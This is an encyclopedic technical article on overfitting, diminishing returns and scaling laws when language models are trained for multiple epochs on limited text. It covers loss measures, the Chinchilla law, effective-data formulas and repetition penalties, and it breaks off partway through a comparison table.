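# Overfitting and regularisation when language models are trained repeatedly on the same text

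## Language model training, epochs and loss

Overfitting occurs when a machine learning model keeps improving on its training examples while its predictions on new examples get worse. Language models overfit when developers have more computing power than text and train on the same text many times. Each full pass through the text is an epoch. The model's error on unseen text falls over the first epochs, then levels off, and rises after enough passes. Regularisation refers to changes to training that delay or prevent this rise. The main methods for language models are heavy weight decay, dropout, masking or replacing some input tokens, and changing the order of the text or the prediction target.

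Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) observed in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that most large models had until then been trained for a single epoch, and that some researchers advised against reusing text at all. By November 2026, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, described training for several epochs on the best sources as common practice.

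### Tokens, prediction and loss

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. A common word is one token, and a rare word is split into several. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that the average English token is about 0.8 words, or four bytes of plain text.

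An autoregressive model takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that follows in the text, then adjusts the model's N parameters (its numerical weights) to make that token a little more likely. No one has to label the text, because the next token serves as the label.

The penalty for each prediction is the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true token. A true token with probability 1/20 costs ln 20, about 3.0 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Probability 1/2 costs 0.69 and certainty costs nothing. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens pays about 10.4 every time. The loss on a whole text of T tokens is the average:

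L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | tokens before t)

Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. If the probability a model assigns to a true token drops from 0.05 to 0.001, the loss on that prediction rises by 3.9 nats, and it takes many slightly better predictions elsewhere to offset the increase.

Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 3.0 nats gives a perplexity of about 20, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. A small change in loss changes perplexity by about the same fraction, so a fall of 0.03 nats lowers perplexity by about 3 percent.

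Bits per byte divides the loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. *Byte Language Models* gives the conversion, *Byte Language Models* (2026) being a study of models that work directly on bytes:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (L / ln 2)

At four bytes per token, a loss of 3.0 nats is 4.3 bits per token and 1.08 bits per byte.

### Comparing losses

Losses per token are not directly comparable between models with different tokenisers. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions over the same text, and each prediction is harder. A loss of 3.0 nats per token on four-byte tokens represents exactly the same compression as 2.25 nats per token on three-byte tokens, because both equal 0.75 nats per byte. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for how well language models fit text, therefore recommends using a single vocabulary for all the models in an experiment, or comparing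 bits per byte if that isn't possible.

Bits per byte depends on the tokeniser, though evaluators often describe it as independent, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) does. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) showed the dependence in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* by scoring untrained models, which spread probability evenly over the vocabulary and should score equally if the measure is independent of the tokeniser. A larger vocabulary splits the text into fewer tokens but raises the loss on each token, and the two effects do not cancel. The vocabulary size with the best score was about 24,000 on English web text and 504 on Hindi. Untrained models using two published tokenisers with the same vocabulary size, 200,000, differed by 0.88 bits per byte. For trained models that had the same layers and documents but different tokenisers, bits per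 byte was also a poor predictor of benchmark scores, with even the strongest correlation accounting for less than a tenth of their variation.

Losses on different corpora are also hard to compare, because some text is more predictable. Licence headers and legal boilerplate repeat set phrases, while forum threads vary more, and training cannot remove this difference. A model with a loss of 2.5 on one corpus may be worse than a model with a loss of 3.3 on another. The difference in loss between two methods can carry over from one experiment to another, provided both methods use the same tokeniser and validation text.

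Developers keep validation text out of training and use it only for measurement. It has to come from the same kind of source as the training text, but none of it may appear in the training text, since a model can score well on a passage by memorising it. Huang and colleagues, for instance, removed exact duplicates from their corpus and dropped every document that shared a paragraph of 13 or more words with the Paloma test sets.

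### The settings of a training run

Training proceeds in steps, each on a small batch of text. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. A learning-rate schedule changes that rate over the run, typically with a short rise followed by a long decay. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that a model does best when the decay fits the planned length of the run. A loss measured partway through a longer run, such as at epoch eight of sixteen, is therefore higher than the loss a run planned to stop there would reach.

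Regularisation makes the training text harder to fit exactly, which is meant to help the model generalise to new text. Data augmentation, a related technique, alters the examples themselves, so each epoch presents a somewhat different version of the same passage.

### The Chinchilla law

In 2022 the standard account of how loss depends on scale came from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with one formula, known as the Chinchilla law after the model they built with it:

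L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because the next word is rarely fully determined by what came before. A/N^α is the added loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from having too few training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The original exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so doubling the training tokens cuts the data term by about 18 percent.

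Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, where a small proportional increase in parameters would reduce the loss as much as the same proportional increase in tokens. Because the exponents are close, N and D should grow almost in step, and their ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter, which gives about 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion for one with 67 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this using the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on over four times as many tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every benchmark, and its perplexity on a Wikipedia test set was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, a difference in loss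 of 0.08 nats.

The fit has held up unevenly. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found β = 0.37 instead of 0.28. This correction strengthens the rule of equal growth, because it brings the formula into agreement with the two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues had used to find the optimum. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the fitted constants barely change under three ways of counting the models' parameters. The formula's weakness is that it adds separate terms for model size and data, which implies that the two never interact. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) measured an interaction across their whole grid of runs. The additive law was off by several percent where model size and data were most out of balance, as they are when a large model is trained on a small text.

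A ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter reaches a given loss with the least training compute, but it is not the point where overfitting starts. Developers routinely go far past it, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. Huang and colleagues checked 257 base models and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for conventional models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those of 10 to 100 billion.

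### Why text runs short

The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If developers train on 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of text they need grows with the square root of compute, so they need about 2.2 times as many tokens each year. Villalobos and colleagues found a similar rate in the 2024 revision of their forecast, with training sets growing 2.4 times a year.

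The supply of text is nearly flat by comparison. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that text on the indexed web grows by 0 to 10 percent a year, and Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, use 3 percent. If these trends continue, the largest training runs would use up the whole effective stock of public human text, around 400 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028.

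The estimate of that stock is uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text is good enough to use and credited repetition with up to a fivefold gain, so their forecast already counts several epochs as part of the supply. The quality threshold is also open to dispute. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models with enough training did best with no quality filter, although unfiltered text still hurt performance at low compute budgets. On the optimistic assumption that all the deduplicated text is usable, the stock is 2.5 to 10 times larger, which postpones the date by one to two and a half years with demand rising 2.4 times a year. Errors in the stock estimate affect the date much less than the gap between the two growth rates does.

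Some kinds of text are already in short supply. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) identifies mathematics, code and languages with little written material as areas where a corpus can be orders of magnitude smaller than the available compute could process. Muennighoff and colleagues report that filtering a large multilingual web collection leaves on the order of 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

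### Counting repeated text

When a model trains on the same text more than once, the amount of data can mean either the number of distinct tokens in the corpus or the total number of tokens processed, including repeats. The table uses separate symbols for the two. Its right-hand column gives values for a small example, a 300-million-parameter model and a corpus about the size of the Basque one.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
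|---|---|---|
| U | unique tokens: the distinct text available | 100 million |
| R | number of epochs | 8 |
| D = R × U | training tokens: everything processed, repeats included | 800 million |
| N | parameters | 300 million |
| D/N | tokens per parameter | 2.7 |
| U/N | unique tokens per parameter | 0.33 |

This model is far too big by the rule of 20, which would call for 6 billion training tokens, or 60 epochs of the corpus. A corpus of 100 million unique tokens would suit a model of about 5 million parameters. But the rule is meant to use compute efficiently. In data-constrained training, where text is scarce and compute is plentiful, researchers deliberately use larger models than the rule recommends. Kim and colleagues, for example, use 300 million parameters by default for 200 million unique tokens.

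Papers count epochs and parameters differently, so their figures need some conversion before they can be compared. Muennighoff and colleagues and Lovelace and colleagues count only the passes after the first, so their 7 repetitions are 8 epochs. Kim and colleagues use D for unique tokens. Huang and colleagues exclude the parameters of the embedding layers, which convert tokens to and from the network's internal numbers. Those layers hold 55 percent of all parameters in their smallest model, so excluding them more than doubles the number of tokens per parameter.

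The Chinchilla law does not include U, the number of unique tokens. Every run used to fit it stopped before the end of its first epoch, so each training token was unseen when the model reached it, and Hoffmann and colleagues could use training loss to estimate loss on unseen text. From the second epoch on, training loss no longer gives that estimate, and researchers have to measure validation loss separately. The formula also counts repeated tokens as new ones. After eight epochs on 100 million tokens (D = 800 million), it predicts a data term 45 percent smaller than after one epoch, the same reduction it predicts from adding 700 million new tokens. Later laws give repeated tokens less weight than new ones. Because A/N^α and B/D^β can only shrink as N and D grow, the original formula cannot predict a rise in loss, whatever its constants.

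## What overfitting looks like when text is repeated

In terms of loss, overfitting begins when validation loss starts to rise while training loss keeps falling. When both losses rise together, the cause is usually something else, such as a learning rate that is too high. A model is not overfitting while its validation loss is still falling, however many times it has been trained on the text.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, separated the effect of repetition from the effect of long training. They generated artificial text with a random process in which each token depends only on the one before it. When they trained a model on an abundant supply of this text, validation loss rose by at most 0.004 nats after its lowest point. They also trained an otherwise identical model on 2 million tokens repeated about 66 times, and its validation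 loss rose by more than 3 nats on the least predictable version of the text.

### Memorisation and diminishing returns

Memorisation is a separate quantity, and researchers define it in several ways. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, counted a training token as memorised if the model's top prediction for that position was the true token. This measure is accuracy on the training text, so it also includes tokens that any good model would guess. They trained models of different sizes on about 103 million tokens and recorded how much each had memorised before the first epoch in which its validation perplexity rose. Larger models had generally memorised more by then. Memorisation therefore grows while validation loss is still falling, and is not in itself a sign of overfitting.

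Overfitting and repetition of training text can also move in opposite directions. Shin and Kim tested random replacement, which swaps some input tokens for random ones during training. On two versions of their artificial text, it cut the rise in validation loss by about 60 percent, but the models reproduced a larger share of 50-token training passages word for word. This matters when the training text is private, because a method that reduces overfitting may not stop a model from repeating it.

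Diminishing returns are a milder problem than overfitting, because the extra epochs waste computing power but don't make the model worse. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained a model with 59 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. The second epoch lowered validation loss by 0.041 bits per byte. Going from 16 epochs to 32 lowered it by only 0.004, and another 32 epochs made no measurable difference.

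### Early reports of harm

Early reports that repetition harms language models did not always separate overfitting from repeated text being less useful than fresh text. In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained one copy of T5, a model that fills gaps in text, on 34 billion tokens once and another on 134 million tokens 256 times. On unseen text, the first filled 64.6 percent of the gaps correctly and the second 61.7 percent. Repeated text therefore helped less than fresh text, which can happen without any rise in validation loss. But they also saw clear overfitting on the 134 million tokens, and none when they repeated a corpus four times larger just as often. Scarce text hurt larger models more. Their biggest T5, trained on 134 million tokens, did worse than the next size down trained on 537 million.

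*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which 90 percent of the training tokens were unique and the rest came from a small subset repeated many times. Repeating 0.1 percent of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform about as well as one half its size. The damage was greatest at intermediate numbers of repeats, around the point where the loss on the repeated subset approached zero. When the repeated share was instead 90 percent, the loss on unseen text could fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that replayed a tenth of the training tokens up to 20,000 times and also found the worst damage at intermediate counts.

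### The U-shaped curve

When a model trains repeatedly on its whole corpus, validation loss usually falls and then rises as the number of epochs increases. Lovelace and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. Repeated tokens keep making up for scarce data, but they also cause overfitting, which grows faster than the number of repeats.

Chai and Xiong measured the curve for eight models, from 14 million to 2 billion parameters, trained on the same 1 billion unique tokens. They trained a separate model for each number of epochs, with a learning-rate schedule planned for that length, so every point on a curve is a finished run. To locate the minimum, they fitted a parabola to the lowest point and its two neighbours. The table gives their results for the six largest models, with loss in bits per byte.

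| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Epoch of the minimum | Loss after 1 epoch | Lowest measured loss | Loss after 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 million | 17 | none by 64 | 1.134 | 1.040 | 1.040 |
| 127 million | 7.9 | 15.3 | 1.106 | 1.015 | 1.019 |
| 252 million | 4.0 | 7.9 | 1.084 | 0.999 | 1.028 |
| 511 million | 2.0 | 5.8 | 1.095 | 0.993 | 1.087 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 4.1 | 1.070 | 0.979 | 1.260 |
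| 2 billion | 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.054 | 0.964 | 1.550 |

Larger models reach a lower minimum loss and reach it sooner, but their loss then rises more steeply. The 2-billion-parameter model has the lowest loss of the group after 4 epochs and the highest after 32, when even the 14-million-parameter model has a lower loss (1.132). Early overfitting is therefore no reason to avoid a large model, as long as training stops in time.

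The trend depends on holding the corpus fixed. Chai and Xiong also trained models of seven sizes, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, so that the corpus grew with the model. On CommonCrawl the minimum stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 epochs at every size. On GitHub code it moved only from 3.1 to 2.5 epochs. Both trends fit their finding that the harm from repetition depends mainly on the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter.

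The epoch at which the minimum occurs depends on the training setup. Chai and Xiong summarise their fixed-corpus runs with a rule that puts the minimum at about 4.5 × (U/N)^0.51 epochs. At 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the rule gives about 7 epochs, but they measured about 4 in the experiment where the amount of text grew with model size. None of their runs used weight decay or dropout, and most settings were run only once.

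Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a much later minimum when they trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of web text. This is 0.5 unique tokens per parameter, about the same ratio as for Chai and Xiong's largest model, which reached its minimum after 3.6 epochs. Chen and colleagues' model reached its minimum loss, 4.015 nats, at epoch 16, and the loss then rose continuously until epoch 100. They used some weight decay and a different optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates), and they measured the loss before the final decay of the learning rate. Any of these differences could shift the minimum.

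### Seen text, unseen text and the order of repeats

Developers often watch for overfitting by comparing a model's loss on its training text with its loss on text it has not seen. The gap between the two widens with more epochs, but in Chai and Xiong's three smallest models it widened even though validation loss had not started to rise by epoch 64. A growing gap can therefore appear long before overfitting, or without it.

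A model with a smaller gap between its loss on training text and its loss on unseen text can still be the worse model. Chai and Xiong trained models of 59 to 511 million parameters on the same 1 billion tokens, repeated the same number of times but in different orders. In the normal order, the model completes one full epoch before it starts the next. In the consecutive order, it reads one shard (a slice of the corpus) the full number of times before moving on to the next. Consecutive replay raised the loss on unseen text by up to 0.46 bits per byte, but it also almost closed the gap. For the model with 511 million parameters and 8 epochs, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte.

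If the loss on unseen text rises while the gap shrinks, the loss on seen text must have risen even more. By the end of a consecutive run, the model predicts the whole corpus worse than it would after a normal run, so overfitting to the whole corpus, as defined above, does not explain its high loss. More likely, the model fits each shard too closely in turn and then forgets most of what was specific to it.

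The order of shards within each epoch hardly matters. When Chai and Xiong reshuffled the shards every epoch, loss changed by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Spreading the repeats over more text helps a little, since concentrating the same number on a smaller subset raised the loss by 0.004.

### Spacing repeats by how quickly models forget

*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the effect of reading a passage lasts. A model with 100 million parameters was trained on 500 billion tokens without repeats. At several checkpoints (saved copies of the model), its loss on passages it had read earlier was compared with its loss on unseen text. Loss was lower on the passages it had read, and this gap peaked about 0.15 billion tokens after reading and had mostly vanished after 1 to 5 billion tokens. The pattern was the same at checkpoints from 20 to 500 billion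 tokens.

They call the interval over which a passage stays memorised in this sense the retention window, and they propose repeating text only after about that long, when the model has begun to forget it. Their measurement also helps explain Chai and Xiong's result. Training on each part of a 1-billion-token corpus eight times in a row takes 8 billion tokens in total, so by the end the model last read seven eighths of the corpus more than 1 billion tokens ago, and much of it has passed out of the window. In the normal order, the model has reread the whole corpus within the last 1 billion tokens.

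To test the proposal, Zuo and colleagues took 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics text and mixed in varying amounts of web text, which lengthened the epoch and the interval between repeats. They tracked accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked after about 30 epochs of 0.85 billion tokens, 125 epochs of 0.95 billion or 175 epochs of 1.6 billion, and then fell. An epoch of 3.2 billion tokens gave nearly the same curve as one of 1.6 billion. These peaks come far later than the minima in validation loss described above, but they are peaks in accuracy on a task, and the model had at least 8 unique tokens per parameter.

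The evidence that spacing itself delays overfitting is weak, because in this design a longer epoch also contains more distinct text, which delays overfitting anyway. Adding web text equal to about 6 percent of the corpus barely changed the interval, but accuracy was much higher than with mathematics text alone. Zuo and colleagues report that, with epochs of 4 billion tokens, repeated text lowered validation loss as fast as fresh text. But that is 40 unique tokens per parameter, more than twice the level at which Chai and Xiong's model with 59 million parameters showed no overfitting. The experiments cover one domain and one model size, and the scheduler that would time repeats automatically does not exist yet.

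### Which text degrades fastest

Chai and Xiong trained a model with 59 million parameters separately on seven kinds of text, using 0.2 billion unique tokens of each. Results improved on every kind through at least 4 epochs. By epoch 16, the loss on GitHub code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen at all. The rise was larger for text with lower unigram entropy, where a few tokens make up more of the text. The correlation was −0.89, though across only seven sources. A compression-based measure, which does not depend on the tokeniser, put the sources in the same order.

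Shin and Kim's results suggest the opposite. They trained a model with 336 million parameters for 10,000 steps, about 22 epochs on their larger corpora. On Korean web text, validation loss ended 2.46 nats per token above its minimum. On census records, which follow a rigid template and are far more predictable, it ended only 0.16 nats above its minimum, although the census corpus was smaller and the model repeated it more often.

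The studies differ in unit, languages and amount of repetition, and the census records are much more repetitive than any source Chai and Xiong used. The harm may not simply rise or fall with predictability, which would reconcile the results. Code contains much that the model can get wrong and also set patterns it can memorise, whereas almost every token in a template is fixed in advance. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Averages over a whole corpus may also not show where the harm occurs, since *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) attributes the decline to uneven learning across tokens.

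### A theory of the late rise

The curves show that validation loss rises but not why. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) offer an explanation in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, based on a much simpler model whose loss they can calculate. In this random-feature model, a fixed random matrix turns each input into N numbers, and training adjusts only the N weights that combine those numbers into a prediction. The model learns from P examples, which it rereads in the same order every epoch. Its loss is the squared difference between prediction and target.

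Now suppose several such models learn from the same examples, each with its own random matrix. The expected loss of one model splits into two parts:

loss of one model = shared error + variance

The shared error is the expected product of two models' errors on the same new input. It measures the error that every model makes because the data is limited. The variance is the remaining error, which depends on a model's particular random matrix.

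Early in training, the model learns the strongest patterns in the data and the loss falls. Weaker patterns take longer. After a time of order P^b, where b sets how quickly the strength of successive patterns declines, the shared error settles towards a constant, while the variance keeps growing roughly as the square root of training time. The examples barely determine the weakest patterns, and fitting them takes large weights whose effect on new inputs depends on the particular random matrix. According to the theory, the late rise in validation loss therefore comes from growing disagreement between models trained on the same text. Averaging the predictions of several models reduces only the variance.

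The result depends on the strong assumptions that the model is linear in its weights, the input features are Gaussian, and training takes infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the number of weights equals the number of examples, the point at which a model can just fit every example exactly. Away from that point, the square-root growth stops. The targets contain no noise, although the next word in real text is partly unpredictable. Yang and colleagues extend the calculation to noisy targets and find the same square-root growth with a larger coefficient, so noise should make the rise worse. Their derivation of the square-root law also assumes, without proof, how the equations behave at late times.

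The equations closely match simulations of the random-feature model, but the evidence from real language models supports them only qualitatively. Yang and colleagues trained 20 models on the same 20 million tokens of web text and estimated how much of the loss could be removed by averaging across the models. This removable loss stayed nearly constant for the first 1,000 steps and had grown about tenfold by epoch 40, as the theory suggests. Square-root growth fits less well. It implies that the loss should rise about 1.4 times as much between epochs 16 and 32 as between epochs 8 and 16, but the ratios were 2.0 and 2.3 in Chai and Xiong's models with 1 and 2 billion parameters. Language models train on cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes without limit, so it is not surprising that the loss rises faster than under squared error.

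Yang and colleagues also measured where the minimum falls in models trained on web text at a constant learning rate. With 100 million unique tokens, the smallest model (11 million parameters) reached its minimum at 21 epochs and the largest (680 million) at 6, which agrees in direction with Chai and Xiong. The two studies disagree on the effect of corpus size. For Yang and colleagues' 85-million-parameter model, the minimum came earlier, at 9 epochs instead of 14, when the corpus grew from 10 to 100 million tokens. Chai and Xiong found that more text allows more epochs. Their model with 1 billion parameters reached its minimum after 4.1 epochs on 1 billion tokens but was still improving at 8 epochs on 4 billion. Yang and colleagues used much smaller corpora and read their minima off checkpoints of single runs, but it is not known which difference explains the disagreement.

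### Best checkpoint and final loss

Because the validation loss curve turns upward, a run's quality can be measured by its minimum loss, which is the lowest validation loss at any checkpoint, or by its final loss, which is the validation loss when training ends. Shin and Kim call the difference between them the overfitting gap. It measures how far the loss climbed and is unrelated to the gap in loss between seen and unseen text.

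Minimum loss and loss late in training can rank the same methods differently. When Shin and Kim trained on source code, random replacement raised the minimum loss from 1.86 to 1.92 nats, which was not a statistically significant difference over three runs. At the end of training, however, its loss was 0.24 nats lower than the baseline's. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, fill-in-the-middle, which rearranges each passage so that the model predicts its middle last, reached a lower minimum than the baseline (3.947 nats against 4.015), but by epoch 40 its loss was higher.

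A method that disturbs the training text usually raises the loss from the start, because the model learns from slightly wrong inputs. It helps only once the loss of an undisturbed model has begun to rise. Comparing the two at the minimum therefore shows the harm and little of the benefit, while comparing them far past the minimum shows mostly the benefit. Shin and Kim saw this balance shift when they planned shorter runs on Korean and Japanese web text. After 2 epochs, replacement raised the minimum loss by 0.06 nats on both. After 8 epochs, it lowered the minimum loss by 0.17 nats on Korean and 0.10 on Japanese.

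Keeping the learning rate too high for too long explains only part of the late rise. When Shin and Kim decayed the rate over the run, the overfitting gap shrank by only 7 to 12 percent.

The minimum loss in a long run can also be misleading, because the learning-rate schedule was planned for the full run. Chai and Xiong compared two ways of repeating text in models with 45 million parameters. One filled half of the training tokens with a subset repeated 32 times, and the other repeated the whole corpus 8 times. Halfway through training, repeating the whole corpus gave less extra loss, at 0.068 bits per byte against 0.116 for repeating the subset. By the end it gave more, at 0.169 against about 0.14, and the order switched only in the last tenth of training.

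The fairest comparison, which also takes the most compute, is to train each method at several lengths, plan the learning rate for each length, and compare the methods' best results. Shin and Kim did this with five lengths from 2 to 8 epochs, and replacement still did better, by 0.16 nats on Korean and 0.08 on Japanese. At the end of their 22-epoch runs on the same corpora, its advantage had been 0.93 and 1.14 nats.

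## How much a repeated token is worth

Researchers measure the worth of repeated text by comparing a model trained on it with a reference model, and the result depends on which reference they choose. Suppose a model trains for R epochs on U unique tokens. Comparing it with the same model after a single epoch on those U tokens shows how much the extra epochs improved it. Comparing it with the same model trained once on D = R × U unique tokens, which uses the same compute, shows how much worse the model is because it repeated text instead of training on fresh text.

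Repeating text can lower a model's loss and still help less than fresh text would. When Chai and Xiong trained their 1-billion-parameter model on 1 billion unique tokens, four epochs instead of one lowered its loss by 0.091 bits per byte, from 1.070 to 0.979. One epoch on 4 billion fresh tokens brought the loss to 0.955, which is 0.024 lower than with repetition.

The gain can also be expressed in tokens:

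value of a repeated token = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

Here U_eq is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss in one epoch. The value is 1 if repeated tokens are as good as fresh ones and 0 if they add nothing. In the example, U_eq is about 2.8 billion tokens and the value is 0.59. The 0.59 is an average over all the repeated tokens, so a token in the fourth epoch was worth less than that.

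The value of a repeated token is harder to measure precisely than the increase in loss from repetition. When Chai and Xiong trained a model with 59 million parameters twice on 25 billion tokens, its loss was 1.0308 bits per byte, against 1.0296 for one epoch on 50 billion fresh tokens. This difference is too small to distinguish from noise. It implies that a repeated token is worth 0.85 of a fresh one, but changing the measured loss by 0.002 can move that estimate anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12. At this scale, loss falls so slowly with more text that a tiny change in loss corresponds to billions of tokens.

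### Effective data

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues extended the Chinchilla law to repeated text. They replaced the training tokens D with a smaller number D′, the effective data, which is the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text. They assumed that each repetition of a token is worth a fixed fraction q of the previous one. Over R epochs this gives

D′ = U + qU + q²U + … + q^(R−1) U

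This is a geometric series. With S = q/(1 − q), it sums to U × [1 + S × (1 − q^(R−1))]. When q is close to 1, q is approximately e^(−1/S), which gives the published formula:

D′ = U × [1 + S × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/S))]

The constant S sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it to 182 runs and found S = 15.4, so each repetition is worth about 94 percent of the one before. The table shows the formula's results with this constant.

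| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of U | Average value of a repeated token | Value of the last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 16.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Their largest experiment agrees with the first row. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a validation loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. This result is the main source of the rule of thumb that training for up to four epochs does almost no harm. Beyond about 16 epochs, the formula predicts sharply diminishing returns, and no number of epochs can make the corpus worth more than 16.4 times its size.

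Like the Chinchilla law, the formula cannot predict a rise in loss, because D′ grows with every epoch. D′ is also never smaller than U, so the predicted loss after any number of epochs is at most the loss after one. But of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single epoch on the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss, by up to 3.21 bits per byte.

Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of the runs in which extra epochs or parameters had raised the loss. They reasoned that a developer would stop training before that point and that better regularisation should prevent the rise. They also tried a variant in which the exponents of the Chinchilla law shrink with repetition, which lets the predicted loss rise. When they fitted it to 296 runs, it made returns diminish much too slowly, so they kept the simpler formula.

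### A penalty for repetition

Lovelace and colleagues treated overfitting as a separate quantity. They first fitted the Chinchilla law to runs of one epoch and used it to predict longer runs as if every repeated token were fresh. The actual loss was higher than this prediction, and they modelled the difference with an added term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

Repeated tokens count fully towards D, but each epoch after the first adds a penalty proportional to the number of parameters per unique token. P is the only new constant.

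This law has a minimum. Each further epoch lowers the data term by less than the one before, while the penalty grows by the same amount every time. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives

R^(1+β) = β × B × U^(1−β) / (P × N)

With the constants fitted to FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text, a model with 250 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens has its lowest predicted loss at about 6 epochs.

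The extended form has four constants and replaces the penalty with P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ. The exponents allow the harm to grow faster or slower than proportionally with the number of extra epochs, the model's size and the shortage of text. On FineWeb, δ was 1.68, so each extra epoch did more damage than the one before.

Lovelace and colleagues fitted these laws to their own runs, which covered models from 15 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 epochs. They did the same for runs on FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational text, and for the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, which used the web corpus C4 and went up to 64 epochs. For the runs of more than one epoch, the table gives R², the share of the variation in loss that a law accounts for. The law in the second row also discounts surplus parameters.

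| Law | New constants | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective data | 1 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Effective data and parameters | 2 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Penalty, simple form | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Penalty, extended form | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The simple penalty beats effective data on all three corpora with the same number of new constants. The C4 result is the strongest evidence, since Lovelace and colleagues did not use those runs to design the law.

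The constants carry over much less well than the formula. With the same training method, P was 0.0231 on FineWeb and 0.0218 on FineWeb-Edu. On C4 it was 0.0029, about an eighth of the FineWeb value. The exponent δ was only 1.04, so there is little sign on C4 that later epochs do more damage than earlier ones. The C4 runs differed in text, model architecture, tokeniser and range of epochs, so it is not clear which difference explains the gap. P also depends strongly on regularisation. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts it by about 70 percent.

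### Cost measured against fresh text

Chai and Xiong measured the cost of repetition without relying on a fitted Chinchilla law. They trained five model sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, on CommonCrawl with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and 1 to 16 epochs. Each repeated run had a partner with the same size, compute and learning-rate schedule that saw only fresh text. The difference in loss between partners, in bits per byte, followed

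excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N/U

The quantity z is the same combination as in the simple penalty, and the exponent is close to 1, so the penalty has nearly the same shape in both studies. The fit accounts for 96 percent of the variation among the 113 runs whose penalty was large enough to measure. N here includes the embedding layers. Without them, the formula needs an extra correction for model size, because embeddings make up 53 percent of the smallest model and 15 percent of the largest.

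For a model with 300 million parameters and 1 billion unique tokens, four epochs give z = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and an excess loss of about 0.018 bits per byte. Sixteen epochs give z = 4.5 and an excess loss of about 0.10 bits per byte. The next table compares these losses with the penalties that Lovelace and colleagues fitted for the same model and corpus. Its figures are in nats per token, assuming four bytes per token.

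| Law and corpus | 4 epochs | 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues, simple form, C4 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
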